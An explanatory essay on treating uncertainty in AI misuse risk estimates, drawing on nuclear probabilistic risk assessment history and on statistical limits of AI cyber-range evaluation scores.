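*Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking* (Drouin, Gilbertson and colleagues, 2017), written for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, recommends using the standard error of the mean to decide how many rounds are enough. The standard error is the standard deviation of the results divided by the square root of the number of rounds. The analyst adds rounds until it is small or stops changing much. In this case, it is about 2% of the mean after 10,000 rounds. That covers only random sampling error, so a million rounds would cut it to about 0.2%, but the developer would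 learn nothing more about its filters.

The exact check uses the fact that multiplying numbers adds their logarithms. If the inputs are independent, the variances of the logarithms add too. The standard deviation of each logarithm is ln F / 1.645, and squaring these gives

0.446 + 0.446 + 0.178 + 0.710 = 1.78

The logarithm of the result therefore has a standard deviation σ of √1.78, or 1.33. The median is still 0.003, and the other results follow from it:

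- The mean is 0.003 × e^(σ²/2) = 0.0073.
- The 95th percentile is 0.003 × e^(1.645σ) = 0.027.
- The limit lies ln(0.01/0.003)/σ = 0.90 standard deviations above the median, which leaves 18% of the distribution above it.

So the developer's best estimate is well under the limit, but the developer also puts the chance that the true rate is over the limit at nearly one in five.

Taking the top of every range would overcorrect for this. It gives 30 × 0.006 × 3 × 0.4 = 0.216, more than 20 times the limit. If the inputs are independent, the chance that the true rate is that high is only about one in 1,500, because their errors partly cancel. The US Environmental Protection Agency's *Guiding Principles for Monte Carlo Analysis* (1997) suggests skipping the simulation when even a deliberately pessimistic calculation gives a result clearly below the level of concern. Here the pessimistic result is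 above the limit and the central one is below it, so the simulation is worth running.

### Which statistic to compare with the limit

The mean is more than twice the median because an upward error by a given factor adds more to the mean than a downward error by the same factor removes. If the true rate is equally likely to be 0.009 (three times 0.003) or 0.001 (a third of it), the mean is 0.005. This effect is larger when the distribution is wider. In the full example, the 18% of cases above the limit account for two-thirds of the mean.

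A developer that compares the median with the limit would approve the model however wide the ranges were, since widening them doesn't move the median. One that compares the mean would also approve it, since 0.0073 is below 0.01, but by a much smaller margin. One that wants to be 95% confident of meeting the limit would reject it, because the 95th percentile is nearly three times the limit.

Each choice can be defended, except perhaps the median. The mean is roughly the probability of a harmful event in the coming year, about one in 140. A company that makes many such decisions would use it to keep the expected number of events down. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) bases its misuse thresholds on expected harm, which is a mean, and American nuclear guidance also usually compares means with its limits. According to Drouin and colleagues, the mean in a typical reactor study falls between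 the 70th and 80th percentiles, and here it falls at the 75th. A regulator that wants more assurance can use a higher percentile, but a percentile doesn't show how far the risk could exceed it. The mean does take the worst cases into account, though analysts know least about those cases.

The developer could also apply the 95% confidence test as a fixed limit with a safety margin. The 95th percentile is nine times the median, so the developer could require its best estimate to be at most one-ninth of the limit. The two rules are equivalent as long as the spread stays the same, but someone first has to calculate the factor of nine.

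Ziosi and colleagues found no specific guidance on how to present AI risk estimates so that they show uncertainty and remain useful for decisions. EPA's principles suggest a reasonable minimum, which is to report the distribution, with its mean, median and 95th percentile marked, alongside the simple point estimate for comparison.

The developer also has to say whether its original numbers were means or medians. If the four inputs had been means instead of medians, with the same error factors, the mean of the result would be 0.003 and the exceedance probability would be 6% instead of 18%. Britton and colleagues warn about this problem in aerospace, where analysts typically treat a point estimate as the mean and then widen the distribution around it. This pushes most of the distribution downward, so more uncertainty can make a design look safer. Britton and colleagues recommend treating the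 estimate as the median by default.

They also warn that experts asked for the 5th and 95th percentiles tend to give something closer to the 25th and 75th. If that had happened with all four inputs here, the real ranges would be much wider and the exceedance probability would be about 35%.

### When the errors move together

The example so far assumes that errors in the inputs are independent. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), which draws on an expert workshop, reports that most current risk models make this assumption and that it is "rarely justified". For example, an AI model that is good at writing malware is probably also good at evading detection. In the invented case, a developer that underestimates its model could therefore be wrong about several inputs at once.

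Inputs can be correlated even when nothing physical connects them. Drouin and colleagues describe a system with two parallel valves that fails only if both valves fail to open. Each valve has an average failure probability of 0.0015, and squaring that gives about 2.3 in a million. But engineers estimated both probabilities from the same data, so if the estimate is too low for one valve, it is too low for the other. When Drouin and colleagues account for this, the average probability that both fail is 6 in a million, 2.7 times as high, and the variance is about 50 times as high.

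To add correlation to the simulation, the analyst draws one shared random number in each round and a separate one for each input. Each z is the sum of the shared number and the input's own number, divided by √2. This gives every pair of logarithms a correlation of 0.5 and leaves each input's range unchanged. In the exact calculation, each pair of inputs adds 2 × 0.5 × σ₁ × σ₂ to the variance, where σ₁ and σ₂ are the standard deviations of the two logarithms. The six pairs raise the total variance from 1.78 to 4.27.

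| Events per year (limit 0.01) | Independent inputs | Correlations of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 0.003 | 0.003 |
| Mean | 0.0073 | 0.025 |
| 95th percentile | 0.027 | 0.090 |
| Exceedance probability | 18% | 28% |

The mean is now two and a half times the limit, so a developer that uses the mean has to reverse its decision, even though its beliefs about each input are unchanged. The mean is higher because bad values now tend to occur together. Good values also tend to occur together, but they can't pull the result below zero, so they don't offset the increase.

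Correlations of only about 0.13 are enough to change this verdict, because they raise the mean to 0.01, and anyone is very unlikely to have enough evidence to tell 0.13 from zero. The exceedance probability changes much less, and it cannot pass 50% while the median is below the limit. The mean is also less reliable than it looks. With correlations of 0.5, the most extreme 1% of draws supply about 40% of it, and capping the impossible values for the safeguards would now lower it by about 5%.

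The 0.5 is invented, like the other figures, and the true correlation could even be negative for some pairs. A developer that finds its model unusually capable may put more work into the filters, and strong filters may discourage attackers from trying. But leaving correlation out is still a guess, because it assumes a correlation of zero. Four inputs make six pairs to consider, and ten make 45. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* gives this as a reason to keep models small, and adds that the extra numbers needed to describe the correlations may be so uncertain that they defeat the purpose. A practical compromise is to run the calculation at several correlations and see whether the decision changes. Here it does, and the developer's managers ought to know that before they approve the release.

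### Choosing the next test

When the inputs are independent, each one's share of the variance shows how much of the uncertainty comes from it. The safeguards contribute 0.710 of the total variance of 1.78, or 40%. The number of attempts and the measured success rate contribute 25% each, and elicitation contributes 10%.

Suppose the developer can fund one more study. It could improve its prompts and tools until it knew the elicitation multiplier exactly. If the multiplier turned out to be 1.5, as expected, the exceedance probability would fall only from 18% to 17%. Or it could pay outside experts to attack the filters, which might reduce the error factor for the safeguards from 4 to 2. If they confirmed the estimate that a tenth of attempts get through, the exceedance probability would fall further, to 14%, even though much of the uncertainty about the safeguards would remain.

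If the experts' study found that 25% of attempts get through the safeguards, the exceedance probability would rise to 40%, and if it found 4%, the probability would fall to 3%. Before the study, the average over all possible findings is still 18%, provided that the developer's original range reflected its actual uncertainty. The developer therefore shouldn't expect a test to make the model look safer. It can expect a clearer answer, and testing the safeguards could move the exceedance probability far enough in either direction to settle the decision.

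The shares do not reflect the cost of reducing each uncertainty, or whether anyone can reduce it at all. A quarter of the variance comes from the number of attempts, which no test of the model can measure. The shares are also harder to interpret when the inputs are correlated. At correlations of 0.5, more than half of the variance comes from pairs of inputs rather than from any single input. If the analyst splits each pair's contribution equally between its two members, the safeguards' share falls to 34% and elicitation's rises to 15%, partly because learning about elicitation now also provides information about the other three inputs.

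### Missing pathways and wrong formulas

The formula and input distributions an analyst chooses fully determine the distribution of the result, as JCGM (2008), an international committee on measurement, explains in its guide to the method. The simulation only calculates that distribution, so running more rounds cannot make up for anything the analyst left out.

Suppose criminals steal a copy of the model and run it without any safeguards. A single attempt a year with the stolen copy adds 1 × 0.002 × 1.5 × 1 = 0.003 events, as much as all ten attempts through the guarded service. A reader could not tell this from the original results. Some modellers include a "leak" term for causes they haven't listed, but Murray and colleagues set theirs to zero for simplicity and acknowledge that they have not included every path to a successful attack. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* concludes that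 many current methods may in effect give lower bounds on risk. A lower bound can still help a developer compare two safeguards, but it is much less useful for showing that a model's risk is below a limit.

Drouin and colleagues call this completeness uncertainty. Analysts can put a pessimistic bound on the omissions they know about, but the guidance relies on other protections, such as safety margins, to cover unknown ones. So even a developer that has calculated a full distribution has a reason to stay some distance below the limit.

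The formula itself may also be wrong. Suppose the testers estimated the multiplier of 1.5 on single tasks, but a real attack requires five such tasks in a row. If better elicitation makes the model 1.5 times as likely to succeed at each task, it makes the whole attack 1.5⁵, or about 7.6, times as likely to succeed. The median then rises to 0.015, and the model fails even the simplest test. Any error in the multiplier also compounds across the five tasks, which raises elicitation's share of the variance from 10% to 73%, so the developer that spent its money studying the filters should have studied elicitation instead.

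Analysts usually deal with this kind of doubt by rerunning the calculation with another plausible formula. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* goes further and recommends keeping several models with different structures, since their disagreements show which assumptions matter most. Comparing models works only if someone thinks of the alternatives. Sometimes it is better not to produce a number. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* applied the same approach to cyberattacks and biological weapons, and found the evidence on biology too thin to support a numerical threshold. Anyone could still have entered four medians and four error factors for a biological attack, and the resulting mean, 95th percentile and exceedance probability would have looked as exact as the ones above.

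## Nuclear reactors: fifty years of probabilistic risk assessment

American nuclear engineers have made calculations like the one above for real pumps and valves since the 1970s. In their method, called probabilistic risk assessment, they list accident sequences and estimate the frequency and consequences of each, along with the uncertainty in both. The first big study greatly understated that uncertainty, and the regulator has since had decades to work out how far it can rely on such estimates.

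### Three questions and a family of curves

*On The Quantitative Definition of Risk* (Kaplan and Garrick, 1981) defines risk by asking what can go wrong, how likely it is, and what the consequences would be. Analysts still use this definition. Each scenario gets one line in a table, with a description, a probability and a measure of damage, and the risk is the whole table. Kaplan and Garrick reject the common formula "probability times consequence" because it equates a rare catastrophe with a frequent small accident. A one-in-a-million chance of 10,000 deaths and a one-in-a-hundred chance of a single death both come to 0.01 expected deaths, though a town might reasonably feel very differently about them.

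If the analyst sorts the scenarios by damage and adds up their probabilities, starting with the worst, the result is a curve that gives the chance of damage above any given size. But the analyst is also unsure of those probabilities. Kaplan and Garrick therefore separate how often an accident would happen, which they call its frequency, from how confident the analyst is, much as the sketch by Buhl and colleagues does. An analyst can then be 90% confident that accidents of a certain size happen less than once in 10,000 years. Each confidence level, such as 50%, 90% or 99%, gives a different curve, so the risk is represented by a family of curves.

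Critics objected that the table is never complete. Kaplan and Garrick answer by adding a line for "other" scenarios and estimating its frequency from evidence, as for any other line. The evidence is that none of these accidents has happened yet, since otherwise somebody would have listed it. This evidence sets only a loose upper bound on the frequency. If an accident has a constant frequency f, the chance of seeing none in T years is e^(−fT), which falls to 5% when f is about 3/T. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975) counted some 200 reactor-years of commercial operation without a meltdown. That record alone supports 95% confidence only that the frequency of unlisted meltdowns was below about 3/200, or 1.5% per reactor-year. Any tighter bound has to come from what engineers know about the plant.

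### One accident at Surry

Analysts fill in the table using two kinds of diagram. An event tree starts with something going wrong, such as a power cut, and works forward, branching wherever a safety system might work or fail. A fault tree starts with the failure of one of those systems and works back to the broken parts and human mistakes that could cause it. This lets engineers estimate how often a whole system will fail, even if it never has, as long as they have failure records for its pumps and valves.

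The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *An Example Risk Calculation* follows one accident at Surry, a plant in Virginia. The plant loses power from the grid and the reactor shuts down, but its fuel still gives off heat, and most of the cooling pumps need electricity. Two diesel generators fail to start. One pump can run on steam, but a valve sticks open, and the pump empties its water tank in about an hour. The operators don't open the valve to the backup tank. The cooling water then boils away until the top of the fuel is exposed.

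| Event | Value |
|---|---|
| The grid fails | 0.0994 per year |
| Generator 1 fails to start | 0.0133 |
| Generator 2 starts, but serves the other reactor | 0.966 |
| Generator 3 fails to start | 0.0133 |
| Nobody restores grid power within an hour | 0.44 |
| Nobody gets a generator working within an hour | 0.90 |
| The reactor's own relief valves close properly | 0.973 |
| A safety valve on the steam side sticks open | 0.0675 |
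| The operators don't open the backup tank | 0.0762 |
| **Product** | **3.4 × 10⁻⁸ per year** |

That is one accident in about 30 million years. But it covers only the most likely of 216 combinations of failures in the same accident sequence, which together have a frequency of 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ a year. The values in the table also come from only one of the simulation's 200 rounds. Averaged over all the rounds, the sequence's frequency is roughly 3.6 × 10⁻⁶ a year, about 15 times as high. As in the cyberattack example, the rounds with high accident frequencies pull the mean far above the result of a typical round.

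The table multiplies 0.0133 by itself to get the chance that both generators fail, about one in 5,700. If one failure in ten has a cause that would stop both generators, such as contaminated fuel, the chance is about one in 680, more than eight times as high. Analysts call this a common-cause failure and look for such causes in a separate step, but the first large study handled them badly.

### The Reactor Safety Study and the Lewis review

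In 1957 the Atomic Energy Commission, which then promoted and regulated nuclear power, published an upper bound on the damage from a large reactor accident. Nobody thought it possible to estimate how likely such an accident was. Fifteen years later the agency decided to try to estimate it. Stephen Hanauer, one of its safety officials, asked, "Do we dare undertake such a study till we really know how?", according to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*.

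Norman Rasmussen, a professor of nuclear engineering at MIT, led some 60 people in a three-year study of the risk of reactor accidents. The new Nuclear Regulatory Commission published the results in October 1975, in a report known as WASH-1400. The team estimated the chance of a core melt at about one in 20,000 per reactor per year, with an uncertainty of a factor of five either way. For 100 reactors, they expected an accident that killed 1,000 or more people once in a million years, about as often as a meteor would kill that many.

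Members of Congress had misgivings about the report, and in 1977 the commission asked a panel led by the physicist Harold Lewis to review it. The panel could not tell whether the estimates were too high or too low, but it was certain that the error bands were too narrow (Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues, 1978, *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*).

Their most striking example concerned control rods, which stop the chain reaction. Rasmussen's team needed the chance that three neighbouring rods would all fail. A single rod fails about once in 10,000 tries. If rods fail independently, three fail together once in 10¹² tries. If one failure in a hundred affects all the rods, the chance is one in a million. The team treated these two values as the ends of a lognormal distribution and took the middle, which is the geometric mean:

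√(10⁻¹² × 10⁻⁶) = 10⁻⁹

The ordinary average of the same two numbers is 5 × 10⁻⁷, which is 500 times the team's figure of 10⁻⁹. The team had no evidence for preferring one average to the other, and Lewis and colleagues wrote that the arbitrariness "boggles the mind". They also thought the lower value absurd, since it assumes that common causes don't exist, yet it pulled the answer down by a factor of a thousand. The team then used 10⁻⁹ in the rest of the calculation without carrying its uncertainty forward, so the final error band was too narrow.

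For the shutdown system as a whole, Lewis and colleagues preferred to rely on operating experience. In 659 reactor-years of records, one plant had found its system out of order during a test. From this they estimated a failure probability of about 6 × 10⁻⁵ each time a reactor needs to shut down in an emergency, four to five times the figure in WASH-1400.

They found some errors that understated the risk and others that overstated it. Rasmussen's team had studied two reactors in detail and applied the results to 98 others without allowing for the extra uncertainty. Some of those others lacked an automatic pump control that made one kind of meltdown ten times less likely at one of the reactors the team had studied. The team also overstated the risk by not accounting for operators' ability to improvise, as they had done during a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in 1975.

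The panel accepted the use of expert opinion, noting that racetrack odds are also opinions and match the results well over the long run. It also endorsed probabilistic risk assessment and wanted the regulator to use it more, above all for comparing accidents. One member, Frank von Hippel, doubted that the method could ever give much confidence that meltdowns were far rarer than experience alone could show. EPRI, the power industry's research institute, argued in *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* that the results in WASH-1400 were probably too pessimistic and, if they were too optimistic, were off by less than a factor of four.

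In January 1979 the commission sided with the Lewis panel. Its chairman sent Congress a statement that the commission no longer regarded WASH-1400's estimate of overall risk as reliable (Hendrie, 1979). The commission told its staff not to use such methods for absolute failure probabilities without adequate data, but allowed them for comparisons. Ten weeks later, part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. A relief valve had stuck open, and operators who misread their instruments had cut back the emergency cooling. WASH-1400's ranking of accidents had been a better guide than its estimate of overall risk, since it had listed small leaks and human error among the important contributors. Lewis and colleagues had complained that the regulator's priorities did not reflect this.

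### NUREG-1150: five plants and 200 samples

The commission published a successor, NUREG-1150, in 1990. It covered the Surry, Peach Bottom, Grand Gulf, Sequoyah and Zion plants. This time the analysts carried uncertainty through the whole calculation, from the first failure to the release of radioactivity.

They used a form of Monte Carlo called Latin hypercube sampling. For 200 rounds, the analyst cuts each input's distribution into 200 slices of equal probability, draws one value from every slice, and matches the values of different inputs at random. With ordinary random draws, 200 rounds have a 37% chance of missing the top slice of a given input, whereas Latin hypercube sampling always includes it. This is an advantage when each round takes a lot of computing and the highest values account for much of the risk.

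Some inputs had never been measured, such as how far the pressure in a full-sized containment building rises when molten fuel breaks through the reactor vessel. *Analysis of core damage frequency from internal events* explains that the project turned to panels of experts when fault trees, statistics and simulations could not settle such questions. The staff trained the experts in stating probabilities and let them discuss the evidence, then interviewed each one separately and averaged the answers. For Surry, three experts estimated how fast the seals on the coolant pumps would leak during a power cut. Averaging whole distributions preserves disagreement, so if one expert expects a large leak and another expects almost none, the combined distribution covers both.

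The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Perspectives and Uses*, the part of NUREG-1150 that compares the plants, gives a distribution for how often core damage would occur at each one. The 95th percentile is between 10 and 100 times the 5th. At Grand Gulf, in Mississippi, the median is about one in a million per year and the 95th percentile is above one in 100,000, roughly ten times the median. In the invented cyberattack example, the 95th percentile was nine times the median. Ranges this wide were normal for reactors that engineers had studied for years, though an AI developer might be embarrassed to publish one.

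The Nuclear Regulatory Commission therefore recommended looking at how much of a plant's distribution lies below a limit, rather than comparing single numbers for two plants or for a plant and a limit. Judged by their distributions, Grand Gulf very probably had a lower frequency of core damage than Surry, while the difference between Surry and Sequoyah meant little. The commission also urged caution with any frequency below one in 100,000 a year, because the analysts had left out some kinds of accident. It gave two sets of results for earthquakes because the Livermore laboratory and EPRI disagreed about how often strong earthquakes occur.

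Surry and Peach Bottom were the two plants that Rasmussen's team had studied, so the commission could compare the results. At both plants the new median was lower, and the old and new ranges overlapped. But the accidents behind the totals had changed, so the overlap is weaker confirmation than it looks. In 1975 loss of cooling water had dominated the risk at Surry, and now power cuts did. Analysts had since learned that the pump seals could fail, which raised the estimated frequency of small leaks tenfold. The plant had also connected the safety systems of its two reactors, which lowered the risk. The ranges overlapped partly because this improvement offset the seal failures that the 1975 study had left out.

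The commission also tried to avoid repeating WASH-1400's poor peer review. It published a draft in April 1989 and set up a special committee, which included Rasmussen, to examine it.

### How the regulator uses a mean

Under a policy it adopted in 1995, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses risk assessment to complement its older engineering rules, rather than relying on these distributions alone. It also uses risk assessment to support defence in depth, which means having several independent layers of protection so that a mistake about one does not lead to disaster.

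The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *An Approach for Using Probabilistic Risk Assessment in Risk-Informed Decisions* (Regulatory Guide 1.174, 2018) applies this policy to owners' requests to change a plant's licence. For example, an owner might ask to keep a plant running for longer while a generator is under repair. The owner calculates how much the change would add to the mean frequency of core damage. An increase below one in a million per year counts as very small. The commission will consider an increase of up to one in 100,000 per year if the plant's total is below one in 10,000, and it does not normally accept larger increases. The limits for a large early release of radioactivity are ten times lower.

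Every combination in the Surry sequence requires generator 1 to fail, so if longer repairs made that failure a fifth more likely, the sequence's mean frequency of 3.6 × 10⁻⁶ would also rise by a fifth, or about 0.7 × 10⁻⁶. That increase alone would count as very small, but the owner would have to add the increases from every other sequence that involves the generator.

This comparison differs from the one that the commission had warned against in 1990, even though a mean is a single number. The mean takes the upper tail into account, and a small increase in risk is only one of five requirements. The change must also comply with the regulations, preserve defence in depth and leave sufficient safety margins, and the owner must monitor its effects. An owner can't give up the containment building just because a calculation shows that the core will almost never melt. The 2018 revision of the guide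 expanded the advice on defence in depth.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs* (2009), which Drouin and colleagues revised in 2017, shows why these other requirements are necessary. The guidance sorts lack of knowledge into parameter, model and completeness uncertainty. Analysts can handle the first two within the calculation, as in the cyberattack example, by giving a failure rate a distribution or trying another model of how a pump seal behaves. For accidents nobody has thought of, the commission relies on margins, layers of protection, and monitoring and corrective action after the decision. It therefore uses both distributions and fixed requirements.

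### How the estimates have fared

The world's power reactors have now run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years. Apart from partial melts at a few early plants, three accidents have destroyed reactor cores: Three Mile Island in 1979, Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima Daiichi in 2011. That is one accident in about 6,700 reactor-years, which is three times the rate WASH-1400 estimated but within its factor-of-five uncertainty. This is a weak test of the estimate because, with three accidents, a 90% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about one in 24,000 to one in 2,600. The Chernobyl reactor was also a Soviet design that Rasmussen's team had not studied.

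American plants had run for perhaps 400 reactor-years before the accident at Three Mile Island. At a rate of one meltdown per 20,000 reactor-years, the chance of a meltdown in that time was about 2%. At the top of the study's range, one per 4,000, it was about 10%. One accident could not refute the study, but it was a reason to favour the upper end of the range.

At Fukushima, three reactors melted down after a single tsunami. If each had an independent one in 20,000 chance of melting down per year, all three would melt down in the same year about once in eight trillion years. But one tsunami can hit every reactor on a coastline, so an analyst who multiplies their separate probabilities will underestimate the risk of the most important accident, in which several melt down together.

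NASA's Space Shuttle failed more often than nuclear reactors do, with two of its 135 flights, or one in 68, ending in disaster. After the loss of Challenger in 1986, the physicist Richard Feynman found that NASA's managers put the risk at around one in 100,000 per flight, while working engineers put it closer to one in 100. The managers' figure did not come from a probabilistic risk assessment. After the loss of Columbia in 2003, NASA raised its calculated estimate, and a spokesman told The New York Times (2005) that this was "because we have a better understanding" of the craft.

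Near the end of the shuttle programme, NASA recalculated the risk of earlier flights. For *Shuttle Risk Progression*, its analysts combined their latest model with what they had learned in 30 years of flying. They concluded that the risk had fallen from about one in nine on the first flight in 1981 to about one in 90 at the end, according to collectSPACE, a space history website. John Shannon, the programme's manager, said there had been "no way to know at the time".

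Even the retrospective figure is uncertain. If the risk had stayed at one in nine, NASA would have had a 6% chance of completing the 24 flights before Challenger without a disaster. Either NASA was lucky or its analysts overestimated the early risk. But the managers' figure was wrong by a factor of thousands, and even a rough assessment would have been much better.

### Leveson's objection and the practitioners' reply

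Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, argues in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011) that better data would not solve the main problem, which is that fault trees model parts breaking, while accidents in complex systems often happen when every part is working as designed. NASA's Mars Polar Lander probably crashed in 1999 because its sensors registered a jolt as the legs unfolded. The software treated the jolt as a landing, as it was programmed to, and switched off the engines in mid-air. No part had broken, so failure rates could not have predicted the crash.

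Leveson also objects to the way analysts multiply probabilities. At Bhopal in India, where a gas leak from a pesticide plant killed thousands of people in 1984, the refrigeration unit, the gas scrubber and the flare tower were all out of action. The company had been cutting costs, and the safety equipment had deteriorated together. An analyst who multiplied a small probability for each failure would have greatly underestimated the chance of all three happening at once. Records of pumps and valves are also little help in predicting how well managers will run a plant in five years.

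Practitioners concede much of this. GAO, the US Congress's auditor, listed missed events and poor knowledge of human behaviour among the weaknesses of these assessments. It added that the uncertainty comes from incomplete knowledge of the plant, not from the method. A regulator that refuses to calculate still has the same gaps in its knowledge. Kaplan and Garrick extend the argument to choices between technologies. If an incomplete list of accidents is a reason not to build a reactor, it is also a reason not to build the alternative, whose list will be incomplete too.

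Practitioners can also point to problems that the method has uncovered. Rasmussen's team traced the largest contribution to meltdown risk in one type of reactor to a check valve, and Lewis and colleagues reported in 1978 that the affected plants had already dealt with the problem. The valve was worth fixing whether meltdowns happened once in 20,000 years or once in 2,000. This is a strong defence of using the method to find weak points, but a much weaker defence of its estimate of total risk, which is too low if analysts have missed a possible accident.

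### What reactors have that AI models lack

Analysts can use a plant's own records and those of similar plants to find how often diesel generators fail to start. No comparable record exists of how often a filter stops a determined attacker, and any figures from last year may not apply to this year's model or attackers.

Reactors also change slowly. Fifteen years after WASH-1400, analysts could return to Surry and find the same reactors with some new equipment. NASA could likewise keep improving a single assessment of the Space Shuttle. Hamlin, Canga and colleagues call this a "living" assessment in *2009 Space Shuttle Probabilistic Risk Assessment Overview*. AI developers replace their models within months, often before anyone has learned much about how the old ones fail.

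The list of accidents is also harder to draw up for AI. A large amount of radioactivity can escape from a reactor only if its fuel melts, so reactor analysts can start from that event and work backwards. Nobody has found a single event that must occur in every AI catastrophe. Reactor assessments also usually leave out sabotage, because a saboteur looks for the weakest point, whereas a pump fails without regard to what else is broken. In AI misuse, the main threat is people who look for the weakest point.

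Researchers who adapt the method to AI therefore have to use expert judgement for much of what reactor analysts take from records. Lewis and colleagues advised that analysts who lack data can still map the accident sequences, but should give bounds where the evidence supports nothing more precise, and state the limits of their knowledge without feeling pressure to quantify everything.

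## A cyber range: how uncertain an evaluation score is

A model's success rate over repeated tests is the nearest thing AI developers have to a pump's failure record. In cybersecurity, some of these tests take place on a cyber range, a simulated computer network for practice attacks. The UK's AISI has tested many models on a range called The Last Ones, which Folkerts and colleagues described in a 2026 paper. The results show how far a score can be from what a model can do.

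### The Last Ones

The range imitates a company network with about 20 machines in four sections. A model starts with access to the network and must complete a chain of 32 steps to take it over. AISI estimates that this would take a human expert about 20 hours. In the standard version, an attempt ends when the model finishes or has used 100 million tokens, the fragments of text it reads and writes. AISI records how many steps the model completes as well as whether it finishes.

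In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that Anthropic's Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the range, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 16. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* later reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. In July, AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) put its average at 17 steps, against 28.5 for the most capable American models.

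AISI has since built harder ranges. On December 1, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that the two OpenAI models had solved the hardest of them in every run they completed, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reported that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded 12 times out of 12.

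### Few runs and few tasks

Suppose a model solves 12 of 20 tasks. Its score is 60%, but a model with a true success rate of 50% or 70% could easily score the same. To find the range of plausible rates, an analyst computes the lowest rate at which the chance of 12 or more successes is at least 2.5%, and the highest rate at which the chance of 12 or fewer is at least 2.5%. These rates, 36% and 81%, are the ends of a 95% confidence interval.

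A score of zero is also uncertain, just as the record of 200 reactor-years without a meltdown was. A model with a true success rate of 14% has a 5% chance of failing all 20 tasks, so after 20 failures the developer can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about 14%.

On The Last Ones, ten attempts per model also give wide intervals:

| Model | Attempts in which it finished | 95% interval for the true rate |
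|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 | 0% to 31% |
| Kimi K3 | 1 of 10 | 0.3% to 45% |
| Mythos Preview, April version | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | 26% to 88% |
| Best result by July | 7 of 10 | 35% to 93% |

The newer version of Mythos Preview finished twice as often as the older one, but this alone is weak evidence that it was better. If both versions had a true completion rate of 45%, their totals would differ by three or more completions about a quarter of the time. AISI had other evidence of improvement, since the newer version also finished Cooling Tower, a second range that no model had finished before, in 3 of 10 attempts.

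Recording that a run stopped at step 31 is more informative than recording only that it failed. But the 32 steps are not 32 separate tests, because a model that gets stuck never reaches the later steps, even those it would find easy. Cooling Tower is about attacks on industrial equipment, but in April Mythos Preview got stuck in the range's ordinary office systems, so AISI could not tell whether the model was bad at attacking such equipment.

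A bigger problem is that ten attempts at The Last Ones are all attempts on one network. Suppose a model succeeds half the time on average across all comparable networks, but its success rate varies between them with a standard deviation of 30 percentage points. An evaluator who picks networks at random and spreads the attempts evenly over them can estimate that average with a standard error of

√(0.09/networks + 0.16/attempts)

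Ten attempts on one network give a standard error of 33 points. A thousand attempts on the same network would only reduce this to 30, while a single attempt on each of ten networks would reduce it to 16. *AgentCyberRange* (2026) tests models on several ranges, more than AISI used at first, with three runs at each step limit. Its charts shade the band between the best and worst runs, as AISI's do. Readers could mistake this band for a confidence interval, but adding runs can only widen it, whereas a confidence interval usually narrows.

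A test also can't measure the limit of a model that always passes it. AISI has a separate collection of shorter cyber tasks, of which only six would take an expert eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six every time, so the collection can't show how much longer the tasks could get before the model failed. Likewise, 12 successes out of 12 on Zero Energy support 95% confidence that GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate on that range is above 78%, but they put no upper limit on what it can do elsewhere.

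### How large the elicitation gap can be

Confidence intervals cover only the luck of the draw under one way of testing. AISI's *More compute, more capability* says that no model finished The Last Ones with a budget below 30 million tokens. If AISI had stopped its ten April attempts with Mythos Preview at 25 million tokens, it would have reported 0 of 10, and the 95% upper bound would have been 26%. With four times as many tokens, the same attempts had a success rate of 30%. The bound would have been sound for a model with 25 million tokens, but nothing obliges an attacker to stop there. A run of 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

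The budget matters more for some tasks than for others. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) gave six models budgets well above the usual level on five tests outside cybersecurity. It also let the models summarise earlier work when their context windows filled up, and submit new answers. Compared with a typical published budget, the larger one added about 12 points each on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions. It added only 0.3 points each on a medical test and SWE-Bench Pro, a software test that evaluators already ran with large budgets.

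The gains in cybersecurity are larger. AISI estimates the length of task, in human expert time, that the best models complete 80% of the time. The estimate is roughly two hours with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task, and 14 hours with 50 million. AISI keeps the lower limit so that it can compare models over time, and acknowledges that it understates what they can do. The lower limit is reasonable for measuring progress but a bad choice for deciding whether a model is safe.

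The token limit also distorts the trend, and it matters far more than the choice of models. AISI had estimated that the length of task models could complete doubled every 4.7 months, and leaving out any single model only moved that estimate to between 4.1 and 5.0 months. But for models released over the past year, AISI found that the trend was about 60% steeper with 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million.

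Tokens are only one part of elicitation. McFadyen and colleagues deliberately used simple methods, so better tools designed for a particular task might get more out of the same model. Their scores also count a task as solved if any of up to 999 answers is right. This can make the scores too high for a use like medicine, where a doctor needs the right answer first time. It is less of a problem for hacking, because a hacker can often see whether an attempt has worked and try again.

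### Turning the gap into a distribution

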